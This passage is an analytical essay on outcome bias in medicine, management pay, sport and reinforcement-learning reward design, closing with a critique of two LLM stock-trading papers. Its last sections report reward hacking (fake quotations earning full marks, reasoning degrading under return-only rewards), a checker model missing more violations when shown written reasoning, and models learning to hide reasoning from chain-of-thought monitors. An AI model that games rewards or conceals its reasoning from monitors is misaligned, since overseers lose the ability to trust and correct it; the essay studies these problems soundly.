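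The second study, by the health economist Manasvini Singh, does measure harm. Published in *Science* in 2021 and summarised by UMass Amherst, it examined 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two hospitals over 21 years. After a caesarean with complications, the physician's next patient was 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to have a vaginal delivery, depending on the statistical model. Complications in a vaginal delivery made a switch to a caesarean 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely. Singh puts the upper estimates at about 50 extra vaginal deliveries and 23 extra caesareans per hospital per year, all potentially inappropriate, in The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*.

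Li and Colby (2021) report in *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room* that when physicians switched delivery methods after complications, the mother or baby was more likely to die, the patient was less likely to go straight home, and outpatient visits increased. They describe these effects as small. The comparison with switches that did not follow complications is sensible, but the decisions were not randomized. Singh acknowledges that it is hard to know which delivery method would have been best for any one patient.

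Li and Colby note that switching would be rational if the two patients were so alike that the first one's complications helped predict how the second would fare. Consecutive patients are rarely that similar. The effect also disappeared when the deliveries were more than 72 hours apart, but a lesson about which method is safer should last longer than that.

Li and Colby call the habit "win-stay, lose-shift", and it is a poor way to learn from results that depend partly on chance. Suppose one method causes complications in 10 percent of patients and the other in 20 percent. A doctor who switched after every complication, and only then, would use the better method for two-thirds of patients, however many years she practised. Each result would affect only her next choice, so she would never learn from the accumulated evidence. The doctors in Singh's study showed only a slight tendency to follow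 the rule, but more experienced physicians followed it more often.

### The standard of care

Courts try to judge a doctor by what she could have known. In malpractice cases, they usually ask whether she gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given in the same circumstances at the time. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through cracks too fine to see, a danger doctors did not then know about. The court found no negligence, and Lord Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles".

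The legal standard judges doctors by the evidence a reasonable doctor would have had, which makes it a version of the subjective ought, similar to the one Mason prefers. It excludes later discoveries and, in principle, bad luck. But expert witnesses normally know how badly the patient was hurt, and Caplan and colleagues' results suggest that knowing this affects their opinion of the care.

A reckless decision that happens to work also rarely reaches a court, because a patient who recovers has no injury to sue over. And ordinary practice can be wrong. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and a doctor who did so then would have met the standard of care. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2024), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, suggest that a few chance recoveries may have sustained doctors' belief in the practice.

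### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

Hospitals also ask doctors to review one another's cases. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* says that the aim is to judge the care independently of the result, and recommends giving reviewers specific questions about what the doctor did. A stronger measure is to remove the outcome from the file, so that it can't sway the reviewer unless something else in the notes reveals it.

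If the file is incomplete, hiding the outcome may deprive reviewers of a useful clue to something the doctor knew but did not write down. Hiding it also does not make them better at judging what the evidence supported.

The larger problem is how cases reach the reviewers. If a hospital reviews only cases that end in harm, reviewers can guess the outcome before they open the file. The hospital also misses most of the bad decisions. Suppose doctors give the sound treatment from the earlier example to 1,000 patients and the reckless treatment to another 1,000. The sound treatment harms 50 patients and the reckless one causes about ten catastrophes. Fair reviewers would clear the 50 sound decisions and criticise the ten reckless ones, but they would never see the other 990 reckless decisions. A random sample of all cases would include reckless decisions as often as doctors made them.

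### Adjusting death rates for risk

A different approach still judges doctors by their results but corrects for how ill the patients were. Since 1994, New York State has published both observed and risk-adjusted death rates for cardiologists who perform angioplasty, a procedure to widen blocked heart arteries, according to *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (2005).

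In the usual method, a statistical model predicts each patient's chance of dying from facts such as age and other illnesses. The sum of these chances is the predicted number of deaths. Suppose one surgeon operates on 200 fairly healthy patients with four predicted deaths, and five of them die. Another operates on 200 very ill patients with 16 predicted deaths, and 12 die. The second surgeon's raw death rate is higher, at 6 percent compared with 2.5 percent, but she had a quarter fewer deaths than predicted, while the first surgeon had a quarter more. If the state's average rate is 4 percent, multiplying it by each surgeon's ratio of actual to predicted deaths gives an adjusted rate of 5 percent for the first surgeon and 3 percent for the second.

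This removes the differences between patients that the model can measure, but luck still has a large effect on the results. If a surgeon is exactly average and the model expects four deaths in 200 operations, she has an 11 percent chance of seven or more deaths and a 9 percent chance of at most one, so a single year's figures could make her look dangerous or brilliant.

The adjusted rate is also weak evidence of whether the surgeon should have operated. Currie and colleagues distinguish skill in deciding what to do from skill in carrying it out, and a death rate for people who had the procedure mostly reflects skill in carrying it out. It leaves out patients who die because a surgeon wrongly refused to operate.

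That omission explains the worry that published death rates lead surgeons to avoid high-risk patients. Suppose a frail patient has a 40 percent chance of dying without an operation and a 15 percent chance with it. The model doesn't include frailty, so it predicts only a 10 percent chance of death with the operation. Operating is much better for the patient, but on average it adds 0.05 more deaths to the surgeon's record than the model predicts, while refusing adds none. A model that predicted the correct 15 percent would remove this average penalty, but a surgeon who fears an unlucky year would still have a reason to refuse, because only refusing guarantees that the patient's death won't count against her.

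### What carries over to an artificial agent

Reinforcement learning has the same problem with refused patients. A system rewarded with the surgeon's adjusted score would learn to turn the frail patient away. A system rewarded for the patient's survival, whether or not it operated, would learn to operate, because an 85 percent chance of survival is better than 60 percent. Using the 10 percent prediction as a baseline for the second system would do no harm, since the prediction doesn't depend on the system's choice. So the designer has to keep scoring the patients whom the system declines to treat.

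Outcome bias matters wherever people, or models trained to imitate them, mark an agent's decisions. Luck averages out when the reward equals the value of the result, but outcome bias would not. Suppose a supervisor gives both the sound and the reckless treatment 6.26 when they succeed and 5.25 when they fail, as in the study of trainees. The sound treatment then averages 6.21 and the reckless one 6.25, so training on these marks would favour the reckless one. Even if the supervisor gave a catastrophe the lowest possible mark of 1, both would average about 6.21, because a ten-point scale cannot represent a loss as large as −10,000. A supervisor who recognised that the treatment was reckless could mark it down every time, which is why she needs to judge the decision independently of its result.

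Some of the doctors' habits don't carry over to reinforcement learning. A policy gradient doesn't inherently give more weight to harm from treating than to harm from not treating. If the reward counts strokes and bleeds equally, a stroke in an untreated patient pushes the policy towards warfarin, just as a bleed in a treated patient pushes it away. But the designer could accidentally recreate the doctors' bias if she recorded bleeds during treatment and overlooked strokes that came months later. The effect of a complication also doesn't expire after 72 hours, since each update stays in the policy until later updates outweigh it.

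An agent's designer also has two advantages over a hospital. She can save exactly what the agent saw before it acted, so reviewers can come much closer to meeting Baron and Hershey's condition that the judge has all the decision-maker's information, although what the agent learned in earlier training is harder to list. She can also use a simulator to give the agent the same patient a thousand times, with chance events varying each time, while a hospital can observe only one outcome of each patient's treatment.

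## Management: paying for results that luck helped produce

Employers often can't see how hard a manager worked, how skilled she is or what she knew when she made a decision, but the results they can see are evidence about all three.

Suppose half of a company's managers decide well and half decide badly, and that good decisions succeed 70 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent. If 100 managers each make one decision, 15 of the 50 good decisions and 30 of the 50 bad ones will fail. A manager who fails therefore has a 33 percent chance of having decided well, and one who succeeds has a 64 percent chance. A longer record is better evidence. If each manager always decides the same way, one who succeeds seven times in ten has an 86 percent chance of being a manager who decides well, and one who succeeds four times in ten has a 13 percent chance.

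Now suppose the employer can inspect the decision, along with everything the manager knew, and can see that it was good. Three in ten good decisions fail, so if this one does, the employer has no reason to think worse of it. The company may still learn something useful for next time, such as that customers dislike the product.

Few employers can judge decisions that well. If a reviewer who is right nine times in ten approves a decision, the chance that it was good is 90 percent before the result is known and 82 percent after a failure. The result adds less information when the reviewer is more accurate, but it still adds some unless the reviewer is never wrong.

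### What pay should depend on

In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström analyzed how to pay a manager whose results depend partly on effort and partly on luck. The employer can see the results but not the effort. If pay is fixed, the manager has no financial reason to work harder. If it depends on results, she bears the risk of bad luck and, if she dislikes risk, will want higher average pay in return.

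In the simplest version, set out in his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the manager chooses between high and low effort. The best contract satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × (1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x))

where s(x) is her pay after result x, and u′ is how much she values one more dollar at that level of pay. The probabilities of the result under high and low effort are f_H(x) and f_L(x). The number λ sets the general level of pay, and μ sets how much pay must vary to make the effort worth her while.

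Suppose low effort leads to bad decisions and high effort to good ones, with the same odds as before. The expression in brackets is 1 − 0.4/0.7 = 0.43 after a success and 1 − 0.6/0.3 = −1 after a failure. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth half as much to the manager when her pay doubles, which makes the left side equal to her pay. If λ is $100,000 and μ is $35,000, she gets $115,000 for a success and $65,000 for a failure. The penalty is larger than the bonus because failure is stronger evidence about her effort than success is. A manager who always decides well earns $100,000 on average.

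Holmström points out that the employer knows this contract makes high effort worthwhile, so it believes the manager worked hard even when she fails. It still has to cut her pay after a failure, because without that threat she would not have made the effort. Like Smart's medal for the man who rescued Hitler, the pay cut is justified by its effect on behaviour. This is probably the strongest argument for rewarding outcomes, since it holds even when the employer thinks the manager was just unlucky.

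Holmström's *informativeness principle* covers any further information the employer might use. Pay should depend on an extra signal if and only if the signal says something about what the manager did that the result doesn't already show. A signal y adds nothing when the joint probability of x and y, given effort e, splits into two factors:

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

The second factor doesn't contain e, so once the employer knows x, it can learn nothing more about effort from y. For example, locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. To give the owner an incentive to lock up, an insurer should therefore charge a fixed amount after any burglary and cover the rest of the loss. Charging more after a bigger theft would only punish the owner for bad luck.

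By the same logic, if the employer can observe the action itself, pay can depend on the action alone. Otherwise, even a very noisy signal of the action is worth using, provided it costs nothing to collect. Economists regard the informativeness principle as the most robust result in this area, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*.

A manager's pay should sometimes depend on things outside her control, because information about luck helps her employer interpret the result. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman maintains a machine that can also break down because of a part he doesn't control. If the employer can find out which part failed, it should pay him more when it was that one.

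Competitors' results provide the same kind of information. If every oil company had a good year, one company's profits say little about its chief executive. Suppose swings in the oil price give profits a standard deviation of 20, and each company's own luck adds an independent standard deviation of 10. The total variance is 500, but comparing the company with the average of many competitors cuts it to about 100. In Holmström's linear model, the best share of profits to pay the manager is

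1/(1 + r × σ² × c″)

where σ² is the variance due to luck, r is her dislike of risk, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly to her. If r × c″ is 0.01, the best share is one-sixth without the comparison and one-half with it. Removing luck lets the employer reward effort three times as strongly.

Relative pay has drawbacks too. Holmström warns that colleagues who are compared may stop cooperating, or may collude to work less hard. He also thinks oil companies generally shouldn't remove the whole effect of oil prices from executives' pay, because executives should consider the price when deciding how much to invest.

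### Do companies filter out luck?

In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) tested the principle on the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. No American chief executive controlled the price of crude oil, which collapsed after Saudi Arabia raised production at the end of 1985. Bertrand and Mullainathan first estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price explained, and then how pay responded to that part.

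A 1 percent rise in shareholders' wealth from any cause went with a 0.38 percent rise in the chief executive's pay, and a 1 percent rise caused by the oil price went with a 0.35 percent rise in pay. A one-point rise in accounting returns raised pay by 2.15 percent when oil prices caused it, compared with 0.8 percent for a rise from any cause, but the 2.15 percent estimate is too imprecise to show that pay responded more to luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan got similar results for 792 large companies in many industries, using exchange rates and each industry's average performance as measures of luck.

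Bertrand and Mullainathan suspected that some chief executives had gained control over their own pay, and could take more in good years because shareholders were watching less closely. In support of this, each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 percent. But a company might also have good reasons to pay more when oil is expensive. Experienced oil executives may be worth more to rivals then, or the company may want to reward those who foresaw the price rise. Bertrand and Mullainathan answer the second suggestion by noting that they measured the average response across companies, so an executive who did no better than the others also got the raise.

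Luck and skill can also be hard to separate, because good managers may benefit more from good luck. In *Using Global Shocks to Understand the Level and Structure of Executive Compensation*, Hummels, Munch and Zhang (2026) found with Danish data that outside trade shocks raised both firms' value and their chief executives' pay. More able executives added over 100 times their pay to the firm's value, partly by limiting losses and partly by gaining more from good shocks. Some of the pay that seems to reward luck may therefore reward executives' skill in using it.

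Researchers agree less on whether bad luck lowers executives' pay as much as good luck raises it. Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, studied 78 oil and gas companies from 1992 to 2016 and found that pay rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down. But Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, looked for this asymmetry across industries in more than 200 versions of the analysis and concluded that it doesn't exist. They could reproduce the earlier finding with the most common method, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method. Their results don't cast doubt on pay for luck itself.

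Companies also reward luck when they hire chief executives from other firms. *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs* reports that lucky chief executives move to better-paid jobs at new firms, and that those firms then perform worse.

### Narrow losses and goalposts

Sport offers cleaner tests, because researchers can find cases in which the result gives an evaluator almost no information. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price studied American professional basketball. Teams that lose by one point have played about as well as teams that win by one point, and the two groups have nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. Once a coach knows the game was that close, knowing who won adds almost no information about his team, so by the informativeness principle the result shouldn't affect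 his plans.

In more than 20,000 games, basketball coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to Price's article *The Blame Game* in Behavioral Scientist. They also reacted to their opponents' free throws, which the defending team can do almost nothing about. When opponents scored 80 percent of them instead of 70 percent, the chance of a line-up change rose by about half a percentage point, a small effect that should be zero. BYU News reports an estimate that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

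Meier, Flepp and Franck later confirmed the basketball result in *Replication*. Lefgren and colleagues had found the same pattern among American football coaches in a 2011 version of their study.

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied soccer shots that hit the frame of the goal, where a tiny difference in the ball's path decides whether the shot goes in. They write in The Conversation that they collected more than 13,000 of these shots, of which 10,679 stayed out. They compared scorers with players who had shot from a similar position and missed.

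The two groups performed equally well on average, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019). But the scorers got significantly more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. The goal helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. That would make sense if managers mistakenly treated the goal as evidence of ability, because new evidence matters most when little is known about a player.

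In the experiment reported in *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), luck affected evaluators' judgments of workers even though the evaluators could see exactly how much effort each worker had made. This weakened the workers' incentive to make an effort. Luck had also affected the judgments of the students who rated medical decisions in 1988.

Brownback and Kuhn tried two remedies for this bias, and neither worked. The first was to let either evaluators or workers control what evaluators learned about luck. Evaluators didn't avoid the information that biased them, and workers used the bias to reduce their own punishments. The second was to have independent third parties judge the workers, but they were no less biased.

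Some evaluators reward luck on purpose. In the experiment reported in *Do Supervisors Reward Observable Luck?*, supervisors did so because they thought it was fair, and they punished bad luck more than they rewarded good luck. Others may not notice how large a part chance played, as Hong and Henrich (2026) found in the experiments reported in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*.

Loewenfeld shows that outcome bias can lead an employer to encourage the worse of two options if it usually pays more than the better one. Suppose two options depend on the same roll of a die. Option B pays the number rolled, in dollars. Option A pays 50 cents less than B, except that it pays $6.50 on a one. A averages $4 and B only $3.50, and A gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum. But B pays more on five rolls out of six, so an employer who rewarded an agent whenever his choice had beaten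 the alternative would teach him to choose B.

### Bonuses and prizes that encourage gambling

A manager who shares in gains but not in losses has a reason to take bad risks. Suppose she gets 10 percent of any profit and nothing if there is a loss. A steady project earns $10 million for certain. A gamble has a 40 percent chance of earning $50 million and a 60 percent chance of losing $60 million, so it loses $16 million on average. Her bonus is $1 million if she chooses the steady project, but averages $2 million if she chooses the gamble.

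Charging the manager 10 percent of losses would solve the problem, but few managers could pay a $6 million bill. Holmström's 1979 model includes a minimum level of pay for this reason. A company can hold back bonuses for several years and cancel them if losses appear, but it can't recover more than it held back.

Targets cause similar trouble. Holmström describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far below it near the end of the month, she may delay sales to get a head start on next month's target. Paying the same commission on every sale removes that temptation.

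A prize for the top performer can reward gambling even more strongly. Suppose ten fund managers compete for one prize. A steady strategy returns 5 percent for certain. A gamble returns 20 percent a quarter of the time and loses 5 percent otherwise, for an average of 1.25 percent. If all ten choose the steady strategy, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize, but a manager who switches to the gamble raises that chance to one in four. Once all ten gamble, each is back to a one-in-ten chance, and the investors' average return has fallen from 5 percent to 1.25 percent. No manager wants to switch back, because a steady manager would win only if all nine others lost money, which happens 7.5 percent of the time.

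Paying managers according to how they perform against competitors removes the effect of luck that all the competitors share, such as a rise in the oil price, but not the effect of luck from risks a manager chooses to take. A winner-takes-all prize gives her a reason to take more of those risks.

The winner may then be someone the company should avoid. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, explain how this can happen. Suppose 90 percent of fund managers are careful, with annual returns that average 5 percent and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The other 10 percent are reckless, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 20 points. If returns follow a bell curve, a single year's return gives these chances that a manager is reckless:

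| Return this year | Chance that the manager is reckless |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | over 99.9% |

An investor should prefer a manager who made 10 percent to one who made 30 percent, because careful managers almost never gain or lose as much as 30 percent.

Similarly, Denrell and Fang (2010) show in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a huge hit can be a sign of poor judgment. Someone who often predicts huge hits will catch more of them than a careful forecaster, but will be wrong more often the rest of the time.

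Holmström's theory allows pay to fall as results improve, if the better result is evidence of worse conduct. In practice, a manager could get around such a contract by hiding or destroying some of the profit. A company can instead look at how much risk the manager took, or refuse to base promotions on a single spectacular year.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that when an organisation keeps removing its worst performers, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even if skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

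### Why not pay for the process alone?

If a company ignores results because they are so misleading and pays managers for deciding well instead, it can pay only for the parts of the process it can see. A manager can fill in the risk assessment, hold the required meeting and consult three experts without thinking hard about any of it.

Holmström's work on jobs with several tasks explains why strong rewards for the visible tasks can make overall performance worse. A manager with limited time who earns a bonus for complete paperwork will spend less time on judgments that nobody can measure. At Wells Fargo, where managers' bonuses depended on selling more products to each customer, some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. The number of accounts was supposed to show good service, as a completed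 checklist is supposed to show careful thought, but both are easy to fake.

Paying for process can also waste what the manager knows. She may have learned from years of conversations that a customer is about to leave, but be unable to prove it to head office. She can act on that knowledge without convincing anyone if her pay depends on results, but has little reason to use it if her pay depends on a reviewer's approval.

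The same pressure leads people to make *defensive decisions*, which they choose because they will be easy to justify. Suppose a well-known supplier fails 20 percent of the time and a new one fails 10 percent of the time. A manager has a 10 percent chance of losing her job if she chooses the well-known supplier and it fails, but a 50 percent chance if she chooses the new one and it fails, because people will ask why she took the risk. Choosing the more reliable supplier therefore raises her risk of dismissal from 2 percent to 5 percent.

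Here the company judges both the result and how the decision looks, and gets a worse choice than it would by judging the result alone. Judging by results also causes a problem if the manager might no longer have the job when they arrive. *Termination Risk and Agency Problems* (Cohen, Levy and Sasson, 2018) examines this with basketball coaches, who may see little point in giving a rookie experience if they could be fired before he improves.

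### When the agent's choices are on record

Some of these arguments depend on facts about employees that don't hold for an artificial agent. An oil company may have to match a rival's offer to keep an executive when oil prices are high, but a learning system can't leave for a competitor. A manager's savings also limit how large a penalty an employer can impose, whereas a designer can subtract 10,000 from the reward for a catastrophe, provided that the training method doesn't shrink the penalty afterwards, as GRPO does when it divides by the spread of the rewards.

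The system also doesn't need extra reward for bearing risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that an employer gains nothing from monitoring an agent who doesn't mind risk. The agent can receive the whole result minus a fixed charge, and will then make the choice that is best on average. A policy gradient with a baseline has nearly the same form, because it trains the system on its reward minus an average.

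But Harris and Raviv's agent already knows the odds, whereas a learning system has to learn them from its results. Removing luck from rewards is worthwhile in management because people dislike pay that depends on luck, and in reinforcement learning because luck makes the system need more attempts.

The main reason to pay managers by results is that employers can't see what they did. That reason is much weaker when a designer has recorded everything the system saw and chose, but it still has some force because reviewers may not be able to judge what was recorded. If they are right nine times in ten, a failure should still lower their confidence in a decision they approved. If a system finds a strategy that none of them understands, its results over many attempts may be the best evidence that the strategy is sound. Results can also reveal that the system failed to look for information. The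 record shows which searches it ran, but a reviewer may not realise that another search would have helped until the system has done badly without it on many similar tasks.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a system to make defensive decisions. A system trained for reviewers' approval would learn to choose the well-known supplier if reviewers preferred it, even though the new one fails half as often.

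## Grading the reasoning instead of the result

A reviewer can grade a system's reasoning before anyone knows how its decision turned out, and a designer can use that grade as a reward. This is easy to try with language models, because they write out their reasoning before they answer and another model can grade it. Two research groups have tried it on stock trading, where returns are easy to look up but a good return may be mostly luck.

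### Rewarding the look of evidence

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on data about twelve large American companies and two index funds. The model read the news, accounts and price history for one company or fund on a given day, wrote a report, and chose between strong buy, buy, hold, sell and strong sell. Training first rewarded a well-organised report, then claims backed by quotations and sources, and finally the right decision.

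Xiao and colleagues set the correct decision for each day by combining the share's price changes over 3, 7 and 15 days, adjusted for how much the price usually moved. They labelled the best 15 percent of days "strong buy", the next 32 percent "buy", and only the worst 15 percent "sell" or "strong sell". Their text says the price changes are future ones, but the algorithm as printed uses past ones, which would reward the model for following recent trends. A correct answer scored 1, the right direction with the wrong strength scored 0.75, and the worst mistake scored −2.25.

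A model that knew nothing about companies could still learn to favour "buy" from these rewards. Always answering "buy" earns about −0.06 on average, compared with −0.33 for "hold" and −0.92 for "sell". Xiao and colleagues deliberately skewed the labels because American shares have tended to rise. They also acknowledge that their data came from large companies in the rising market of 2024 and 2025, which biased the model towards buying.

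In a test covering June to August 2024, the model earned 8.1 percent on Nvidia shares and 3.3 percent on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, more than any rival tested. Xiao and colleagues say they kept those months out of training, but the training data ran from January 2024 to May 2025, so news and accounts from later months could have revealed some of what happened.

The reward for evidence checked only its form. A bullet point earned full marks if it had an opinion of 15 to 90 words, a quotation in italics and a source in a special typeface, whether or not the quotation was real. The model's sample report on Microsoft describes a "golden cross", which means the 50-day average price has risen above the 200-day average. But the same sentence gives a 50-day average of $388.54, which is below the 200-day average it gives of $411.72. The bullet point would still earn full marks because it has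 an opinion, a quotation and a source.

An earlier version, Trading-R0, had stricter rules about layout. Some of its reports had neat headings and balanced sections, but their analysis was nonsensical or missing. Similarly, managers paid for complete paperwork can fill in a risk assessment without thinking about risk.

### Marking the argument as well as the return

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that compares the model's reasoning with the evidence. The model, Qwen3-8B, receives a daily market briefing of about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and one of 15 investing styles to follow, such as looking for reliable dividends. It then chooses some Chinese shares and explains why. The return, r, is how much more those shares earn over the next ten days than the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, after trading costs.

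A program first picks out the passages in the briefing that mention the chosen shares, which cuts the judge's reading to about 10,000 tokens. The judge, another language model, then gives three scores:

1. how well the passages support the reasoning;
2. how well the decision follows from the reasoning;
3. how well the decision fits the passages.

The average of the three is s, which runs from 0 to 1. The reward is

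r × (0.5 + s) if the shares beat the index

r × (2 − s) if they don't

Sun and colleagues compared this with multiplying the return by s. The table shows the reward under each rule when the shares do 10 points better or worse than the index.

| | Well argued (s = 1) | Badly argued (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, asymmetric formula | +15 | +5 |
| Loss, asymmetric formula | −10 | −20 |
| Gain, simple multiplication | +10 | 0 |
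| Loss, simple multiplication | −10 | 0 |

Simple multiplication lets the model escape the penalty for a losing trade by arguing badly. After training with this rule, its reasoning scored 0.71 on winning trades and 0.58 on losing ones. With the asymmetric formula, it scored 0.97 on losing trades.

The model writes its reasons before the price moves, so it can't know which trades will lose. At most, it can give worse reasons when a loss looks likely. Trades with weak evidence may also lose more often, which would produce a gap even if the model weren't avoiding penalties. But the high score under the asymmetric formula suggests that the multiplication rule was the main cause.

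### Four months of trading

Sun and colleagues trained on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested on Chinese and American shares from July to October 2025. They trained one version on returns alone and another with a fixed bonus for reasoning (r + 2s). The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Version | Return, China | Judged grounding, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US |
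|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 16.9% ± 4.0 |
| Returns only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 12.6% ± 1.2 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.004 | 11.4% ± 2.8 |
| Asymmetric formula | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.97 | 0.001 | 15.3% ± 4.3 |

Training on returns alone made the model more profitable in China but much worse at basing its reasons on the briefing. Grading the reasoning prevented that decline without lowering its return there. This is the paper's best result, though the model was trained on the same score used to measure its success. Sun and colleagues describe only one judge, so the model may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. They also stopped training at a fixed point, and they say longer training might have taught the model to exploit the judge.

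The evidence that grading the reasoning improves trading is much weaker. In China, training with the asymmetric formula gave almost the same profit as training on returns alone. In the US, the asymmetric formula did 2.7 points better, but with five training runs of each, that gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The untrained model did best of the four there, so none of the training seems to have carried over to American shares.

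Those standard deviations also leave out most of the effect of luck, because all the runs traded through the same four months, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods. Sun and colleagues also tested models without further training. Three larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned less than Qwen3-8B in China but more in the US. With so few periods, that reversal could easily be due to chance.

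Risk may also explain part of the models' profits in the Chinese market. The CSI 300 rose 17.9 percent during the test. The models earned more than the index but took more risk, which usually raises returns when the market is rising. The index's Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe rate by how much returns vary, was 3.31, and no model's was above 3.07.

The result also depended on how much of the briefing the judge read. When the judge read all of it instead of selected passages, the trained model earned 26.5 percent in China, less than it had before training.

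### One rising market, many attempts

A year of training gives this system about 240 trading days. With 15 styles and eight attempts at each prompt, one pass through the data produces nearly 29,000 attempts. These average out luck less well than the same number of independent attempts would, because the year contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods and a single piece of news can lift the results of hundreds of attempts at once.

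If n results each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

More attempts shrink only the second term. With a correlation of 0.3, the 120 attempts made on one day provide about as much information as three independent ones.

Measuring returns against an index removes some of this shared luck. GRPO also subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts at a prompt, which removes anything that raises all eight equally. Sun and colleagues say this removes the market's trend, but some of it remains if the attempts choose shares that respond differently to the market. For example, if some shares usually move one and a half times as much as the index, a 4 percent rise in the index lifts them 6 percent, and they beat it by 2 points without any skill on the model's part. If four attempts choose those shares and the other four match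 the index, the average reward is +1, so the attempts that chose the volatile shares get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

In a year when the market mostly rises, this happens repeatedly, and the model learns to prefer volatile shares. It would then lose more than the index when the market fell. An industry that does well all year could mislead it in the same way. As with forecasts of a single event, bigger groups wouldn't help.

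The designer could compare each choice with shares that carry similar risk, or train on years that include falling markets. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method through full market cycles.

### Is noise to blame?

Sun and colleagues call the decline in the model's reasoning *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. They attribute the decline to market noise, writing the return as r = r* + ξ, where r* is the value the reasoning justifies and ξ is noise that averages zero. When the noise is large, they argue, training can't distinguish sound reasoning from luck.

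The last step doesn't follow, because noise that averages to zero hurts badly argued trades as often as it helps them. It does make learning slower and less steady. Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiments also had noisy results, and their model still learned accurate probabilities when the training method didn't distort the rewards.

Two other explanations seem more likely. If training rewards only returns, the model earns the same reward when it invents its reasons, as long as it picks the same shares. And if certain shares did well for most of the training year, the model could learn to pick them regardless of the briefing. Sun and colleagues describe this second problem, but it comes from luck shared by many attempts, and it would remain even if each return were less noisy. They could test their explanation by adding independent random noise to the returns during training, which should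 make the model's reasoning worse if they are right.

The asymmetric formula doesn't reduce the noise either. Sun and colleagues calculate that it cuts the variance by 75 percent when a badly argued trade makes money. But it also doubles the loss when such a trade loses money. Take a trade that is equally likely to gain or lose b points against the index, so that its true value is zero. Under the formula, its average reward is

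b × (s − 0.75)

and its standard deviation is 1.25 × b, however good the argument is. The raw return has a standard deviation of b, so the formula makes the reward a quarter noisier. If it helps, it does so by making good arguments pay.

Unfortunately, it makes well-argued gambling pay too. At s = 0.97, the model's average score in China after training, a bet worth nothing earns an average reward of 0.22 × b, so a larger bet earns more. An even chance of gaining 10 points or losing 12 loses a point on average, but its average reward is about +1.2. (GRPO then rescales these rewards, which can distort them further.)

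In the Chinese test, the asymmetric version's largest fall from a peak was 12.0 percent, compared with 9.8 percent for the untrained model. The asymmetric formula may not be responsible, because the version with the fixed bonus also fell by 12.0 percent, and a fixed bonus doesn't favour larger bets.

### What the judge can't see

A grader who doesn't know how a decision turned out applies the subjective ought if they ask whether it was the most sensible choice on the evidence. This can solve problems that rewards based on results can't. A grader who knows that a reckless treatment carries a small risk of catastrophe can mark it down however many patients recover, and won't give a weak argument a higher grade because the market rose.

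The judge in *Trade-R1* checks only whether the reasons match the evidence and whether the decision follows from them. A bad decision can pass both tests. Suppose a doctor prescribes the reckless treatment, writing that the last fifty patients given it all did better than with an ordinary cure. Her facts are right and her decision fits them. The judge would need information about the catastrophe she left out to mark the decision down. In *Trade-R1*, the judge also receives only the passages about the shares that the model chose, so it can't detect when the briefing contained a better case for another company.

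Good-sounding reasons can also mislead a judge. In a British security test described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a model checking another model's actions missed 19 percent of violations, but 51 percent when it also saw the full written reasoning. Hospital reviewers who don't know the outcome face a similar risk, because they rely on notes written by the doctor they are judging.

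The written reasons may not be the ones that led to the decision, either. A model could choose shares because they have been rising, then look for news that justifies the choice. Training a model not to write down bad reasoning can also teach it to hide that reasoning without changing what it does, as *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* explains. Google avoids training on the output of its monitors so that the written reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour, according to the safety report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning of some models during training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this did not clearly make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The damage probably depends on what the grader rewards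 and how strongly.

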